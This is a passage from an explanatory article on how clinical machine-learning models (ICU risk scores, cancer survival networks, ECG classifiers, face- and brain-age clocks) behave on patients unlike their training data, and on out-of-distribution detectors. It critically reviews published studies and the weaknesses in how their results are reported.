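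To measure the harm from leaving kidney failure patients out of training, researchers would need to train one model with them and one without, then compare the two models' results on the same group of kidney failure patients. Both training sets should be the same size, since a model trained on fewer patients is usually worse. The researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds and compare calibration as well as AUC.

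Ulmer and colleagues also trained models with no patients left out, but they reported those models' AUCs only for all test patients together, not for those with kidney failure separately. The drop in AUC from leaving kidney failure patients out of training could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than the whole gap. It would be more than the gap if these patients would otherwise have been easier to rank than average.

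The same problem affects their main warning, that models trained without emergency admissions would make poor but confident predictions for these patients. Emergency admissions make up 87% of the Boston data, so removing them leaves only about a seventh of the training patients. The low AUC of 0.71 to 0.75 could come from the missing type of patient, the small training set or the difficulty of predicting death after an emergency.

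### Whether the models noticed

A wrong risk score would be less dangerous if it came with a high uncertainty estimate. Ulmer and colleagues tested whether each model's uncertainty was higher for patients from the group left out of training than for ordinary test patients. They measured this with another AUC, where 0.5 means that uncertainty is no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups. They calculated uncertainty from the predicted probability for single networks, and also from the disagreement between versions of the model for ensembles and similar methods.

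None of these methods reliably picked out any missing group except newborns. In the Boston data, newborns also differed most from the training patients, with significantly different averages for 70% of inputs. The figure was 57% for patients with kidney failure, but many of those differences may be small, because in a dataset this large even a small difference in averages is statistically significant. About 30% of inputs differed even when the group left out was simply men or women. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the eICU patients, those with planned admissions were scattered among the others.

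A single network's uncertainty also depends only on the risk it predicts. A risk near 0% counts as certain and a risk near 50% as uncertain, whether or not the network was trained on similar patients. If a network gives most planned admissions a low risk, those predictions will count as certain even if its training data included no planned admissions. This may be why the networks did particularly badly at recognising this group.

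In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 different inputs. For most models, measured uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme, when it should have risen. The detection AUC dropped far below 0.5, meaning that corrupted records usually received lower uncertainty scores than real ones. The theorem about ReLU networks predicts this false certainty for extreme values.

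Two kinds of network were exceptions. One was an ensemble that keeps its members' predictions diverse by holding each member close to a different random starting point. The other was the poorly fitted network omitted from the table, which Ulmer and colleagues suspect did well only because it had learned so little. Two methods that model the patients' data directly, without predicting death, also passed this test, but they failed to detect most of the patient groups left out of training.

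Finally, Ulmer and colleagues trained models on one database and tested them on the other. Although the two databases barely overlap, the neural networks' AUC for predicting death was about 0.87 in both directions, slightly higher than on test patients from the database they were trained on. Models can therefore still rank patients well on unfamiliar data. The two methods that model the data directly were best at detecting the change of database. Some networks also detected it when trained on Boston patients and tested on eICU, but not when trained on eICU and tested on Boston patients.

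### Patients made worse by computer

Leaving out a diagnosis tests a score only on patients the hospital recorded. Researchers can instead construct artificial patient records with conditions that are rare in the data. Pias, Afrose and colleagues used this method in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025) to test models that predict death in intensive care and five-year survival from cancer.

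For intensive care, the researchers started with the records of five real patients from the Boston database who had survived and had healthy vital signs. They changed one or more vital signs to dangerous levels for the full 48 hours, staying within the range found in the database. For example, a patient might breathe far too slowly while everything else stayed normal. Together with some smaller sets, this produced 177,507 test cases. The models were supposed to give each critical case a risk above their alarm threshold of about 22%.

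Pias and colleagues report that the models missed 66% of the critical cases. The results for three of the models show how much this depended on the test:

| Model | Critical cases caught, one abnormal vital sign | Critical cases caught, several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM (a network for time series) | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM (processes each measurement separately first) | 22.4% | 69.3% |

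The channel-wise network gave patients who were breathing dangerously fast an average risk of only 5%, and its predictions did not respond to very slow breathing. The standard LSTM predicted higher risk for both very high and very low systolic blood pressure, but not for low oxygen. The logistic regression could flag at most one end of each range as dangerous, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases.

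Pias and colleagues also tested 12 cases in which vital signs worsened gradually instead of staying at one level. They used the LSTM to generate these cases, changing a healthy record step by step in the direction that most increased its error. On average, the three models detected 44% of them.

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, reacted more strongly than the LSTM but still missed slow breathing and high fever. Pias and colleagues also tried giving deaths more weight in training and generating artificial death cases from the real ones, but neither helped much because the real deaths in the data cover only a limited range of conditions.

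The cancer models were trained on American registry data from 248,751 patients with breast cancer and 205,555 with lung cancer. When Pias and colleagues increased the recorded tumour size of three breast cancer survivors, the neural network's predicted chance of survival never fell below its alarm threshold. When they increased the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, the network raised an alarm in 66.4% of cases. Across all the breast cancer tests, it was right 48.9% of the time. The lung cancer network did better, raising alarms in 80.1% of the tumour size cases and 92.9% of the lymph node cases.

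### Are constructed patients a fair test?

These percentages depend on the outcomes assigned to artificial patients. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 intensive care cases. Pias and colleagues labelled the rest using published healthy ranges, so a patient whose vital sign stayed at a dangerous level counted as a death. But many real patients survive two days of high blood sugar, so a model that gives such a patient a 15% risk of death might be right even though the test counts it as a miss.

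The labels are even weaker for breast cancer. Pias and colleagues labelled constructed patients as unlikely to survive if they had a tumour of almost any size, cancer in the lymph nodes or a cancer grade of 2 or more. But everyone in the registry had breast cancer, and 87% of them survived five years. Even among the 3,002 real patients with the most aggressive grade, 79% survived. When the researchers changed the records of surviving patients to show this grade, the network flagged only 6.7% of them as at risk. That counts as a failure in the test, but predicting survival for most such patients would usually be correct.

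Some of the constructed patients are also impossible. Tumour sizes went up to 986 mm, almost a metre, and 95% of the breast cancer cases in this test had tumours larger than 50 mm. The tests of consciousness used the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up separate scores for opening the eyes, speaking and moving. One test patient had the lowest scores for eyes and movement but the highest for speech, which describes someone who holds a sensible conversation without opening their eyes or moving. It is unclear what risk a model should give such a patient.

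Pias and colleagues acknowledge that poor results were "somewhat expected" because the constructed patients differed so much from the training data. They argue that the failures are still unacceptable because such conditions could occur in real life. That argument is good for realistic cases, such as a patient who is breathing too slowly, but not for unrealistic ones, such as a metre-wide tumour.

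The more convincing results compare two versions of the same patient, because judging them doesn't require knowing the true risk. When Pias and colleagues raised six vital signs to dangerous levels at once, the logistic regression wrongly gave every patient a lower risk than before, partly because it had learned that risk falls as temperature rises and applied that rule even to high fevers. The channel-wise network gave a 58% risk to a patient with a slight movement response and a 1% risk to an otherwise identical patient with none, who should not have been rated so much safer.

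The test therefore gives good evidence that these models can react in the wrong direction to rare values. But the 66% figure is weak evidence of how often they would miss real patients, because the constructed cases all came from a handful of real patients and were not chosen to match how often each condition occurs. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, nevertheless states that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if current models were used. Intensive care databases also contain many seriously ill people, so the tests concern values that are rare in training rather than diseases that are absent from it.

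### Losses between hospitals

Studies that test a model at a new hospital use real patients rather than invented ones, and their results give a baseline for judging the other losses. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of the studies had tested their model at a hospital that supplied no training data. On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower there than in the original data, and in about half of cases it fell by more than 0.05. The largest fall was 0.391, but some models improved, one by 0.140.

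The kidney failure gap of 0.04 to 0.07 is thus similar in size to the ordinary loss when a model moves to a new hospital. But the hospital figure is an average over all patients there, while the kidney failure gap compares one group with everyone else. Neither figure separates the model's faults from differences in how hard the patients are to rank.

Rockenschaub and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They regard a large improvement in AUC at a new hospital as a sign that its patients differ from the original ones, which makes the two AUCs hard to compare. They therefore train another model on the new hospital's own data and report its AUC as an upper limit on what was achievable. Training a model on patients with the left-out diagnoses would have provided a similar reference point for those diagnoses.

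The review's average may understate the problem for two reasons. Researchers who test their model elsewhere may have built it to transfer well, so the untested models could be worse. The tests also covered a narrow set of hospitals, since 83% of the validated studies used MIMIC or eICU data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for patients with sepsis, found that testing was still limited, with only 27 of 75 studies reporting a test on outside data.

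AUC can also understate the practical damage. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction competition in which the AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital. But when the organisers scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, using them there was worse than making no predictions at all.

Losses can be much larger for models built around one disease. *Colorectal Cancer ICU Risk Model Fails External Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *BMC Cancer* study of elderly patients with colorectal cancer in intensive care. The model's AUC fell from 0.825 in the Boston data to 0.615 in eICU, and it overestimated the risk of death. The eICU sample was small, so the true loss is uncertain. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger body of evidence, a review of 28 studies on dangerous drops in body temperature during surgery. In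 that review, a ranking measure equivalent to AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on outside data.

Neural networks sometimes transfer worse than simpler models, but not always. *A machine learning model for prediction of cardiac arrest-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) tested five models on 719 patients from another database. The neural network had an AUC of 0.679 and detected 11.6% of the kidney injuries, while logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 and detected 67.8%. But in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), which predicted deaths among patients with brain and nerve conditions, the neural network's AUC in the eICU database was 0.767, slightly above logistic regression's 0.754. The best model had an AUC of 0.801, but about 70% of the patients it flagged as likely to die survived to leave hospital.

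### Results for patients with other illnesses

A hospital-wide average can hide poor results for one disease. Some recent studies of ECG scores therefore report results separately for patients with other conditions, and most found little difference. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (2025) tested a network that detects a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps a normal share of its blood. The network's AUC stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 in groups defined by age, body mass index, high blood pressure and diabetes. *Using AI-ECG to Stratify Long-Term Mortality Risk and Prognosis in TAVR Patients* (2026) studied patients with replaced heart valves and likewise found no significant difference in the score's performance between those with and without diabetes or an irregular heartbeat.

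Conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure are so common that a hospital's training data would normally include many people with them. These results are reassuring about familiar combinations of illnesses, but they do not show how well the network performs on a disease that was missing from its training data.

In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a rarer condition, left bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal reaches the left side of the heart late and changes the shape of the whole ECG. They wanted to detect weak pumping in these patients, defined as the heart pumping out 40% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. They compared a general network trained on 364,845 ECGs, about 1.8% of which showed the block, with networks of the same design trained only on ECGs that showed it.

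On 1,334 ECGs from another hospital, all from patients with the block, the general network had an AUC of 0.899, and the two specialised networks had AUCs of 0.879 and 0.841. The specialised networks were each trained on only about 6,500 ECGs, so the comparison suggests that a large amount of general data can be more useful than a small amount of data about the right disease. It does not show that the general network could have performed well without any examples of the block in its training data.

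The general network's alarm threshold performed much worse than its ranking. It flagged 96.6% of the ECGs from patients with weak pumping, but also 59% of those from patients whose hearts pumped adequately. Because the block often accompanies weak pumping, a network may give high scores to anyone with the block, which would make a threshold chosen for general patients too low.

Lee and colleagues also trained the general network further on ECGs with the block. Its AUC hardly changed, at 0.903. False alarms fell to about 10% of the ECGs from patients without weak pumping, but missed cases rose from 3.4% to 28% of the ECGs from patients with it.

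## When a model trained on healthy people gives a patient an abnormal score, is it measuring disease?

If an aging clock trained on healthy people estimates that a 60-year-old with cancer has a biological age of 66, the extra six years could be an effect of the disease, an error the model makes on patients like this one, or both. We can't determine which from the estimate alone, because nobody knows a sick person's correct biological age.

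### What the age gap contains

For a group of patients with the same disease, the average age gap is a sum of three parts:

mean gap = *D* + *S* + *E*

*D* is the real effect of the disease, in years of aging. *S* is error shared by everyone measured the same way, such as everyone scanned on one machine. *E* is disease-specific error. For example, a drug might make patients' faces swell, and the network might respond to swelling as it does to age.

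Researchers usually measure healthy controls on the same equipment. The controls' mean gap is *S*, so subtracting it from the patients' mean gap leaves *D* + *E*. The table shows three invented diseases, each with a mean gap of +6 years.

| | *D* | *S* | *E* | Patients' gap | Controls' gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease ages the body, no specific error | +4 | +2 | 0 | +6 | +2 | +4 |
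| Disease does not age the body | 0 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Disease ages the body more than it seems | +9 | +2 | −5 | +6 | +2 | +4 |

The measurements are identical in all three rows. Recruiting more patients and controls would make the estimate of the four-year difference more precise, but would not show how much of that difference is due to disease.

Controls are still essential because patients and controls can share a large error. *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders* used a public model called ENIGMA to estimate age from brain scans. The estimates exceeded actual age by a mean of 10.86 years in patients, but also by 8.18 years in controls. The brain's outer layer measured thinner in this study than in scans from the machines that supplied the training data, and the model gives older estimates for thinner outer layers. Subtracting the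 controls' figure leaves 2.68 years, whereas a reader without controls might have attributed all 10.86 years to depression and anxiety.

*D* is also hard to define. A disease can damage the brain in ways that healthy aging never does, and a number of years can't describe that damage exactly. At best, the clock ranks patients by how badly the disease has affected them.

### The case for training on healthy people only

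Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) defend training only on healthy people in *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*. They acknowledge that developers normally train a network on data very similar to the patients it is meant for. FaceAge instead uses healthy people to define what is normal at each age, and treats a patient's departure from normal as the signal. They hypothesize that this departure reflects the difference between a person's calendar age and biological age rather than model error.

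Adding patients to the training data could destroy that signal. Suppose the data included many 60-year-olds with kidney failure, all labelled with their calendar age. The network would learn not to raise its age estimate for signs of kidney failure. These patients' age gap would shrink towards zero even though they were just as ill, and the clock would look more accurate.

Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) argue in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity for disease* that undiagnosed illness in a supposedly healthy cohort has a similar effect. Differences caused by illness make age harder to predict, so training favours features that illness does not affect. For their own brain clocks, they therefore excluded everyone who had ever received a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis, even if it came after the scan.

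This is a good argument that healthy-only training keeps *D* in the gap. But it gives no reason to think *E* is small, because training still does not constrain the network's output for other kinds of bodies.

The argument also assumes that the training group is normal. FaceAge's training photographs came from a public collection with many actors and politicians, some of whom may have had cosmetic surgery or had their pictures retouched. If famous 60-year-olds look like ordinary 55-year-olds, the network will overestimate the age of ordinary people. Bontempi and colleagues discuss this risk but expect the size and variety of the collection to average out much of the bias.

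### FaceAge in cancer patients

FaceAge uses one network to find the face in a photograph and another to estimate the person's age. Bontempi and colleagues developed it with photographs of 58,851 people they presumed healthy, using 56,304 for training and 2,547 for a first check. Its average error was 4.09 years for people aged 60 and over. They then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients in the Netherlands and the United States, using photographs hospital staff had taken before radiotherapy.

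The cancer patients looked 4.79 years older than their age on average, compared with 0.35 years for the healthy people in the first check. But hospital staff used ordinary cameras without professional lighting, so health was not the only difference between the two sets of photographs. A fairer comparison is with 535 clinic patients who had benign tumours or ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast condition that has not spread into surrounding tissue. They looked a median of 3.41 years older than their age, compared with 4.55 years for the cancer patients.

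About three quarters of the cancer patients' gap therefore also appeared in people without invasive cancer. The remaining 1.1 years is statistically significant but much smaller than the five years usually quoted. The study's abstract describes the 4.79 years as an increase over the non-cancer group, but in the results section it is measured against the cancer patients' own ages.

The survival results are stronger evidence that the gap carries information about health. Among 4,906 Dutch patients, each extra decade of face age was associated with a 43% higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.43). After adjustment for calendar age, sex and tumour type, the difference fell to 15% (hazard ratio 1.15), so these factors accounted for much of the original association, but not all of it. For lung cancer alone, the association was no longer significant after adjustment for age and sex.

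The adjusted hazard ratio was also 1.15 among 573 American patients with cancers of the chest, and 1.12 among 717 with advanced cancer receiving palliative care. The adjustments listed for these two groups do not include calendar age, so ordinary aging could explain part of both results. In the chest group, calendar age was a slightly weaker predictor, with a hazard ratio of 1.08 that was not statistically significant.

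Other findings are mixed. Current smokers looked almost three years older than other patients, as a measure of health should show. But the gap between face age and actual age did not differ significantly between patients who were fully active and those whom illness had limited. Bontempi and colleagues take this to mean that face age captures something that doctors' ratings of fitness miss. But we would expect the same result if the gap had little to do with how ill the patients were.

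Bontempi and colleagues also tested whether FaceAge could help doctors predict which of 100 palliative patients would survive six months. The doctors' AUC was 0.61 when they had only a photograph and 0.74 when they also had the patient's chart. It rose to 0.80 when they could also consult a risk model that included face age. But that model also used ten clinical facts, such as the number of hospital admissions, and its AUC without the doctors was 0.81. A model with the same clinical facts and no photograph might have helped the doctors just as much.

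Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age and Predict Cancer Outcomes* says the doctors' predictions were only slightly better than a coin flip, even with clinical context. That fits their AUC of 0.61 from photographs alone, but not the 0.74 they reached with charts.

A cleaner test changed only one input to TEACHH, an existing survival score for palliative patients, replacing calendar age with face age. With face age, median survival was 2.5 months instead of 2.9 in the highest-risk group and 2.2 years instead of 1.9 in the lowest-risk group, so the score separated the groups slightly better.

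### Two photographs of the same person

Comparing two photographs of the same patient removes any error that stays constant. If a network adds four years to its age estimate because of an old scar, it does so for both photographs, so the difference between the estimates is unaffected.

The FaceAge team used this approach in a 2026 study of patients who had at least two courses of radiotherapy. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos*, the study covered 2,279 patients. The researchers divided the change in face age by the time between photographs, and found that the median patient's face aged 40% faster than the calendar. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) gives the median survival times:

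| Time between photographs | Fastest facial aging | Slowing facial aging |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 4.1 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 to 2 years | 6.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 2 to 4 years | 15.2 months | 36.5 months |

The association was strongest when the photographs were at least two years apart. The Particle.news summary *AI Tool’s Photo-Based Aging Rate Predicts Cancer Survival* reports that the result for the middle interval was not statistically significant.

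Random error may explain why longer intervals worked better. If each estimate is off by about 3 years at random, the difference between two estimates is off by about 4.2 years. The estimated rate of facial aging is then off by 8.5 years per calendar year when the estimates are half a year apart, but by only 1.4 when they are three years apart.

A constant disease-specific error cannot explain these survival differences, but an error that grows with treatment could. Patients whose cancer is advancing may lose weight or hair between photographs, or take steroids that make the face swell. A network that responded to these changes would predict death because the changes accompany severe illness, even if they had nothing to do with aging. That may not matter to a doctor who only wants a prognosis, but it matters to anyone who reads the result as a rate of biological aging.

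The study may also provide little evidence about models trained only on healthy people. According to the Harvard Gazette, a new version of FaceAge learned from 40 million faces, then 700,000 faces of known age, and finally 24,000 cancer patients with known outcomes. If so, the new version no longer defines normal from healthy people alone. But the same article says the first version's training data included 6,000 cancer patients, while Bontempi and colleagues used none, so its description of the new version may be unreliable too.

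### Why a more accurate clock can detect less disease

A larger gap on a brain clock may reflect greater effects of disease on the brain. *Unravelling pathological ageing with brain age gap estimation in Alzheimer’s disease, diabetes and schizophrenia* reports mean gaps of about 9 years for Alzheimer's disease, 5 for type 2 diabetes and 2 for schizophrenia, which roughly matches how much each disease changes the brain's structure. *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures* cites gaps of about 2 years in people with Parkinson's disease without cognitive impairment, and more than 7 years in those with it.

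If the gap measured departure from normal, a clock that predicted healthy people's ages more accurately should detect disease better. Schulz and colleagues tested this on brain scans from 46,381 UK Biobank participants. They trained three clocks on 27,538 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. One was a simple linear model with about 1,400 parameters that used precomputed measurements, such as the volume of each brain region. The other two, a transformer with 10.1 million parameters and a convolutional network (a common design for images) with 46.2 million, used the scans themselves.

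They then compared patients who had conditions such as depression, epilepsy or Parkinson's disease with controls of similar age, sex, education and income. The linear model was the least accurate at predicting age, but its age gaps separated patients from controls best. For depression, the largest patient group, training the deep networks on more people or for longer made the networks' age gaps less useful. Choosing the most accurate of several training runs had the same effect.

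Part of the linear model's advantage could come from its different inputs. Schulz and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment using only linear models and varied a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. When they raised the penalty above the level that best predicted age, the age estimates became less accurate but, up to a point, separated patients from controls better. The strongly penalised models relied more on total grey matter volume, which many brain diseases reduce, and less on local features that track age closely.

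An invented example shows why this can happen. Suppose a clock estimates age from two brain measurements. Measurement A predicts age with a typical error of 3 years, and a certain disease does not affect it. Measurement B has a typical error of 6 years, unrelated to A's error, and the disease raises its age estimate by 6 years.

| Weight on A and B | Typical error in healthy people | Patients' mean gap | Gap divided by typical error |
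|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.45 |
| 50% and 50% | 3.4 years | 3 years | 0.89 |
| 0% and 100% | 6 years | 6 years | 1.00 |

Training for accuracy would produce the clock in the first row, because A is the more reliable guide to age, but that clock is the worst at separating patients from healthy people. The patients' gap also ranges from 1.2 to 6 years, even though their disease is the same in every row and both measurements are correct. The size of the gap therefore depends on the clock's design as well as on the disease, and a small gap doesn't prove that someone is healthy.

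Schulz and colleagues point to a similar result for clocks that estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, where more accurate age predictions were more weakly linked to death. But across ten studies, *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* found no overall relationship between the accuracy of brain clocks and their usefulness.

*UK Biobank MRI data can power the development of generalizable brain clocks* (Capó, Vitali and colleagues, 2025) reports linear models that estimated age with errors of less than a year and separated people with dementia from healthy people with an AUC of up to 0.90. The errors were calculated after a correction that may make them look smaller than they are. Still, the dementia result shows that a model tuned for accuracy can detect a disease that changes the brain severely.

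### Predicting the disease directly

Even if a gap consists entirely of disease, it may be a poor way to find patients. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Brain Age as a Specific Marker of Brain Health*, compared brain age with networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's dementia. Their brain clock had learned from 53,542 people. They tested several ways of using it to separate people with dementia from healthy people of the same age and sex:

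| Method | AUC with 997 people for training and tuning | AUC with 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Age gap alone | 0.70 (needs no further training) | – |
| New classifier using 64 internal values from the brain clock | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Brain clock retrained to recognise dementia | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Network trained only to recognise dementia | 0.92 | 0.69 |

A dementia network trained from scratch on 50 people thus did about as well as the age gap from a brain clock trained on more than 50,000. With 100 people, the network's AUC was 0.75. Retraining the brain clock gave somewhat higher figures than training from scratch when data were scarce, but the differences were not statistically significant.

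The clock's 64 internal values were far more informative than its final age estimate. The network had therefore picked up features that differ in dementia, although it was trained only to predict age. Most of that information was lost when the network reduced the values to a single age. Retraining the clock on local healthy people to correct for scanner differences raised the gap's AUC only to 0.71, so shared error was not the main problem.

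The main limitation of direct training is that it requires patients with a known diagnosis. A network that recognises Alzheimer's disease may be useless for another illness, whereas a brain clock might respond to many diseases, including those without training data. Tan and colleagues accept that brain age may be useful as a general marker of brain health. They chose Alzheimer's disease because age is its largest risk factor, which should have favoured the clock.

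### Does the gap predict which patients die?

If the gap were random error, it would not predict which patients die sooner. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy Among Patients With Early-Stage NSCLC* (Lee, Haugg and colleagues, 2026) tests this more strictly than the first FaceAge study did in its American patients. It followed 670 people aged 60 or over who received radiotherapy for early lung cancer, and analysed calendar age and face age together.

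Among patients of the same calendar age, each extra decade of gap was associated with a 39% higher death rate, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 71%. With the gap held constant, each extra decade of calendar age was associated with a 45% higher rate. The two increases are about the same size, as the idea of biological age requires.

But this kind of analysis cannot check whether the average gap is accurate. If FaceAge wrongly added ten years to every lung cancer patient's age, the hazard ratio for the gap would stay the same, because it depends only on differences between patients. The median gap here was 2.2 years, smaller than the 3.41 years among the earlier study's patients without invasive cancer, even though people who receive this treatment instead of surgery tend to have other serious illnesses. The gap may be smaller because these patients had a median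 age of 77, and aging clocks usually underestimate the age of old people.

The link with death was also too weak to be very informative about an individual patient. The best of the age measures Lee and colleagues compared, which combined face age with an age based on lung function, had an AUC of only about 0.6 for predicting death within a year.

*Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* cites a study of 669 older adults in which each extra year of brain-age gap was associated with a 6% higher death rate. The participants came from a general cohort, so the result supports the gap as a marker of health in old age but does not show what the gap means in people with a particular brain disease.

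### Do different models agree?

Another check is whether different clocks agree. Networks that fit the same healthy people equally well can make different predictions for someone unlike those people, but a real effect of disease should appear in all of them. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce, 2026) applied four public brain clocks to 1,634 people. The table shows the results for healthy people.

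| Model | Average error across four datasets | Mean gap, young Polish adults | Mean gap, older American adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 12.4 years | +12.6 years | −13.6 years |
| DeepBrainNet | 6.2 years | +8.2 years | −4.8 years |
| Pyment | 3.9 years | +1.4 years | −4.9 years |
| BrainAgeNeXt | 3.7 years | −1.5 years | −2.6 years |

Among the older Americans, all four clocks gave larger gaps for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy people, and larger gaps still for people with Alzheimer's disease. Even ENIGMA, by far the least accurate, separated all three groups clearly. This is good evidence that the differences between groups reflect disease.

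The average gap for the same healthy older Americans ranged from −2.6 to −13.6 years, depending on the clock. All four clocks underestimated the age of healthy people in their eighties, by an average of 4.4 to 18.3 years. An 85-year-old with Alzheimer's disease could therefore have a negative gap, which a user would read as a young brain. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce conclude that one person's gap cannot be interpreted in isolation.

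Even the healthy volunteers' negative gaps have two possible explanations. The clocks usually underestimate old people's ages, which may have produced the gaps. Or the volunteers' brains may really have been unusually healthy, since the study had strict entry rules. Their ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were also smaller than is typical for their age.

Clocks can also agree because they share an error. The two most accurate clocks both relied heavily on the ventricles, which grow with age. Hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid, also enlarges the ventricles, so both clocks might overestimate the brain age of a young patient who has it.

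A finding of no difference is just as hard to interpret. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce compared 169 people with long COVID, who reported lasting problems with memory or thinking, with 47 controls. No clock showed a significant difference between the groups. Earlier tests of the same patients had found no clear cognitive impairment, so their brains may have been essentially normal for their age. But the earlier work also found slight shrinkage in a few brain regions, which the clocks may have been too insensitive to detect.

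Clocks based on different organs agree even less. Lee and colleagues calculated a "lung age" from each patient's height and how much air they could breathe out in one second. Its correlation with face age was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median patient was 77 years old, with a face age of 79 and a lung age of 98.

Both measures were related to survival, so neither is worthless even though they disagree. The face and lungs may decline at different rates, especially in smokers. If so, calling either number the patient's biological age is misleading. The highest lung age was 139, which cannot be anyone's actual age, although it correctly indicates very weak lungs.

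### Repeat scans and simulated damage

Scanning the same person twice within a short time measures random error. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce cite a 2023 comparison of this kind for public brain-age software. Repeat scans cannot detect disease-specific error, because a network that gives the wrong score for a brain with a scar will probably make a similar error on the second scan.

Scans taken years apart are more informative. If a large gap meant faster brain aging, people with large gaps should lose tissue faster afterwards. Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Schulz and colleagues, found that brain age at a single scan mainly reflected stable differences between people, and was related more to early-life factors than to later change in the brain. A patient with a gap of five years may therefore have had the same gap at 30, long before falling ill. Scans from before and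 after diagnosis could show whether a particular disease widens the gap, although treatment might also alter the later scan.

Researchers could digitally shrink one region in a healthy person's scan by a known amount, then compare the clock's estimates before and after. Because everything else in the scan stays the same, any change in the estimate must come from the simulated damage. Shrinking the region in several steps would show whether the estimate rises steadily, jumps or moves in the wrong direction. Repeating the test with damage that healthy aging never causes, such as the cavity left by a stroke, would show how the clock behaves outside its training data.

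None of the brain-age studies described here ran this test. The closest result comes from Kang and colleagues, who raised facial age estimates by adding specks to photographs, deliberately producing a small-scale version of disease-specific error. Simulating tissue loss could reveal the same fault in a brain-age model, but not how much a given loss matters to a patient's health. To learn that, researchers would have to follow real patients with the same damage.

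## Can software recognise an unfamiliar patient before scoring them?

Before a hospital relies on a risk score, it can check whether the patient resembles the people in the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each patient an unfamiliarity score. If that score exceeds a threshold, the hospital can withhold the risk score or show it with a warning. The detector usually needs no examples of a disease missing from the training data, because it measures only how far a patient differs from that data.

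Researchers usually report a detection AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest detectors reuse the risk model's output. One takes the probability of the likeliest outcome, called the maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. A predicted risk of death of 3% gives a confidence of 97%, and so does a predicted risk of 97%. Another detector uses entropy:

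*h(p)* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the predicted risk is 0% or 100% and peaks at 0.69 when it is 50%. With only two possible outcomes, both measures rank patients in the same order. Neither can distinguish an unfamiliar patient from a familiar one whose risk really is 50%.

An ensemble can sometimes tell these two patients apart. If *T* networks predict risks *p*₁ to *p*ₜ with an average of *p̄*, their disagreement is

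*u* = *h(p̄)* − average of *h(p*₁*)* to *h(p*ₜ*)*

If every network predicts 50%, the two terms cancel and *u* is 0. Networks A and B from the creatinine example predict over 99.9% and 0.03% for a patient with a creatinine of 6. Their average is also about 50%, but each prediction is close to 0% or 100%, so *u* is 0.69. At a creatinine of 1.5 they predict 7.6% and 2.4%, and *u* is only 0.007, although one risk is three times the other.

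In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) used this measure to look for unseen heart diseases. They point out that disagreement is zero when the predictions are identical, even if the patient is unfamiliar.

### Distance from the training patients

A detector can instead measure how far a patient lies from the training patients. The Mahalanobis distance *d* takes account of how measurements vary together:

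*d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here *z* lists the patient's values, μ lists the training averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together.

Suppose two blood tests have a correlation of 0.9, and we express both results as standard deviations from the average. A patient at +2 on both tests has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the average. A patient at +2 on one and −2 on the other has a distance of 8.9, although each result is just as unusual on its own. This makes the method suitable for detecting odd combinations of ordinary values.

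Detectors usually apply the formula to the values in the network's last hidden layer. They average these values across the training patients with each outcome, then measure the new patient's distance from the nearest average. But a network trained to predict death may have discarded the information that distinguishes a new disease, and no distance calculated from that layer can recover it.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures a new patient's distance to the *k*-th closest training patient, so it doesn't assume that the data form a single cloud around an average. The choice of *k* matters for rare diseases. If *k* is 10 and the training data include five people with a disease that sets them far apart from the rest, the next patient with it will still look unfamiliar, because the tenth-closest neighbour will be someone without it.

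### Models of the patients' data

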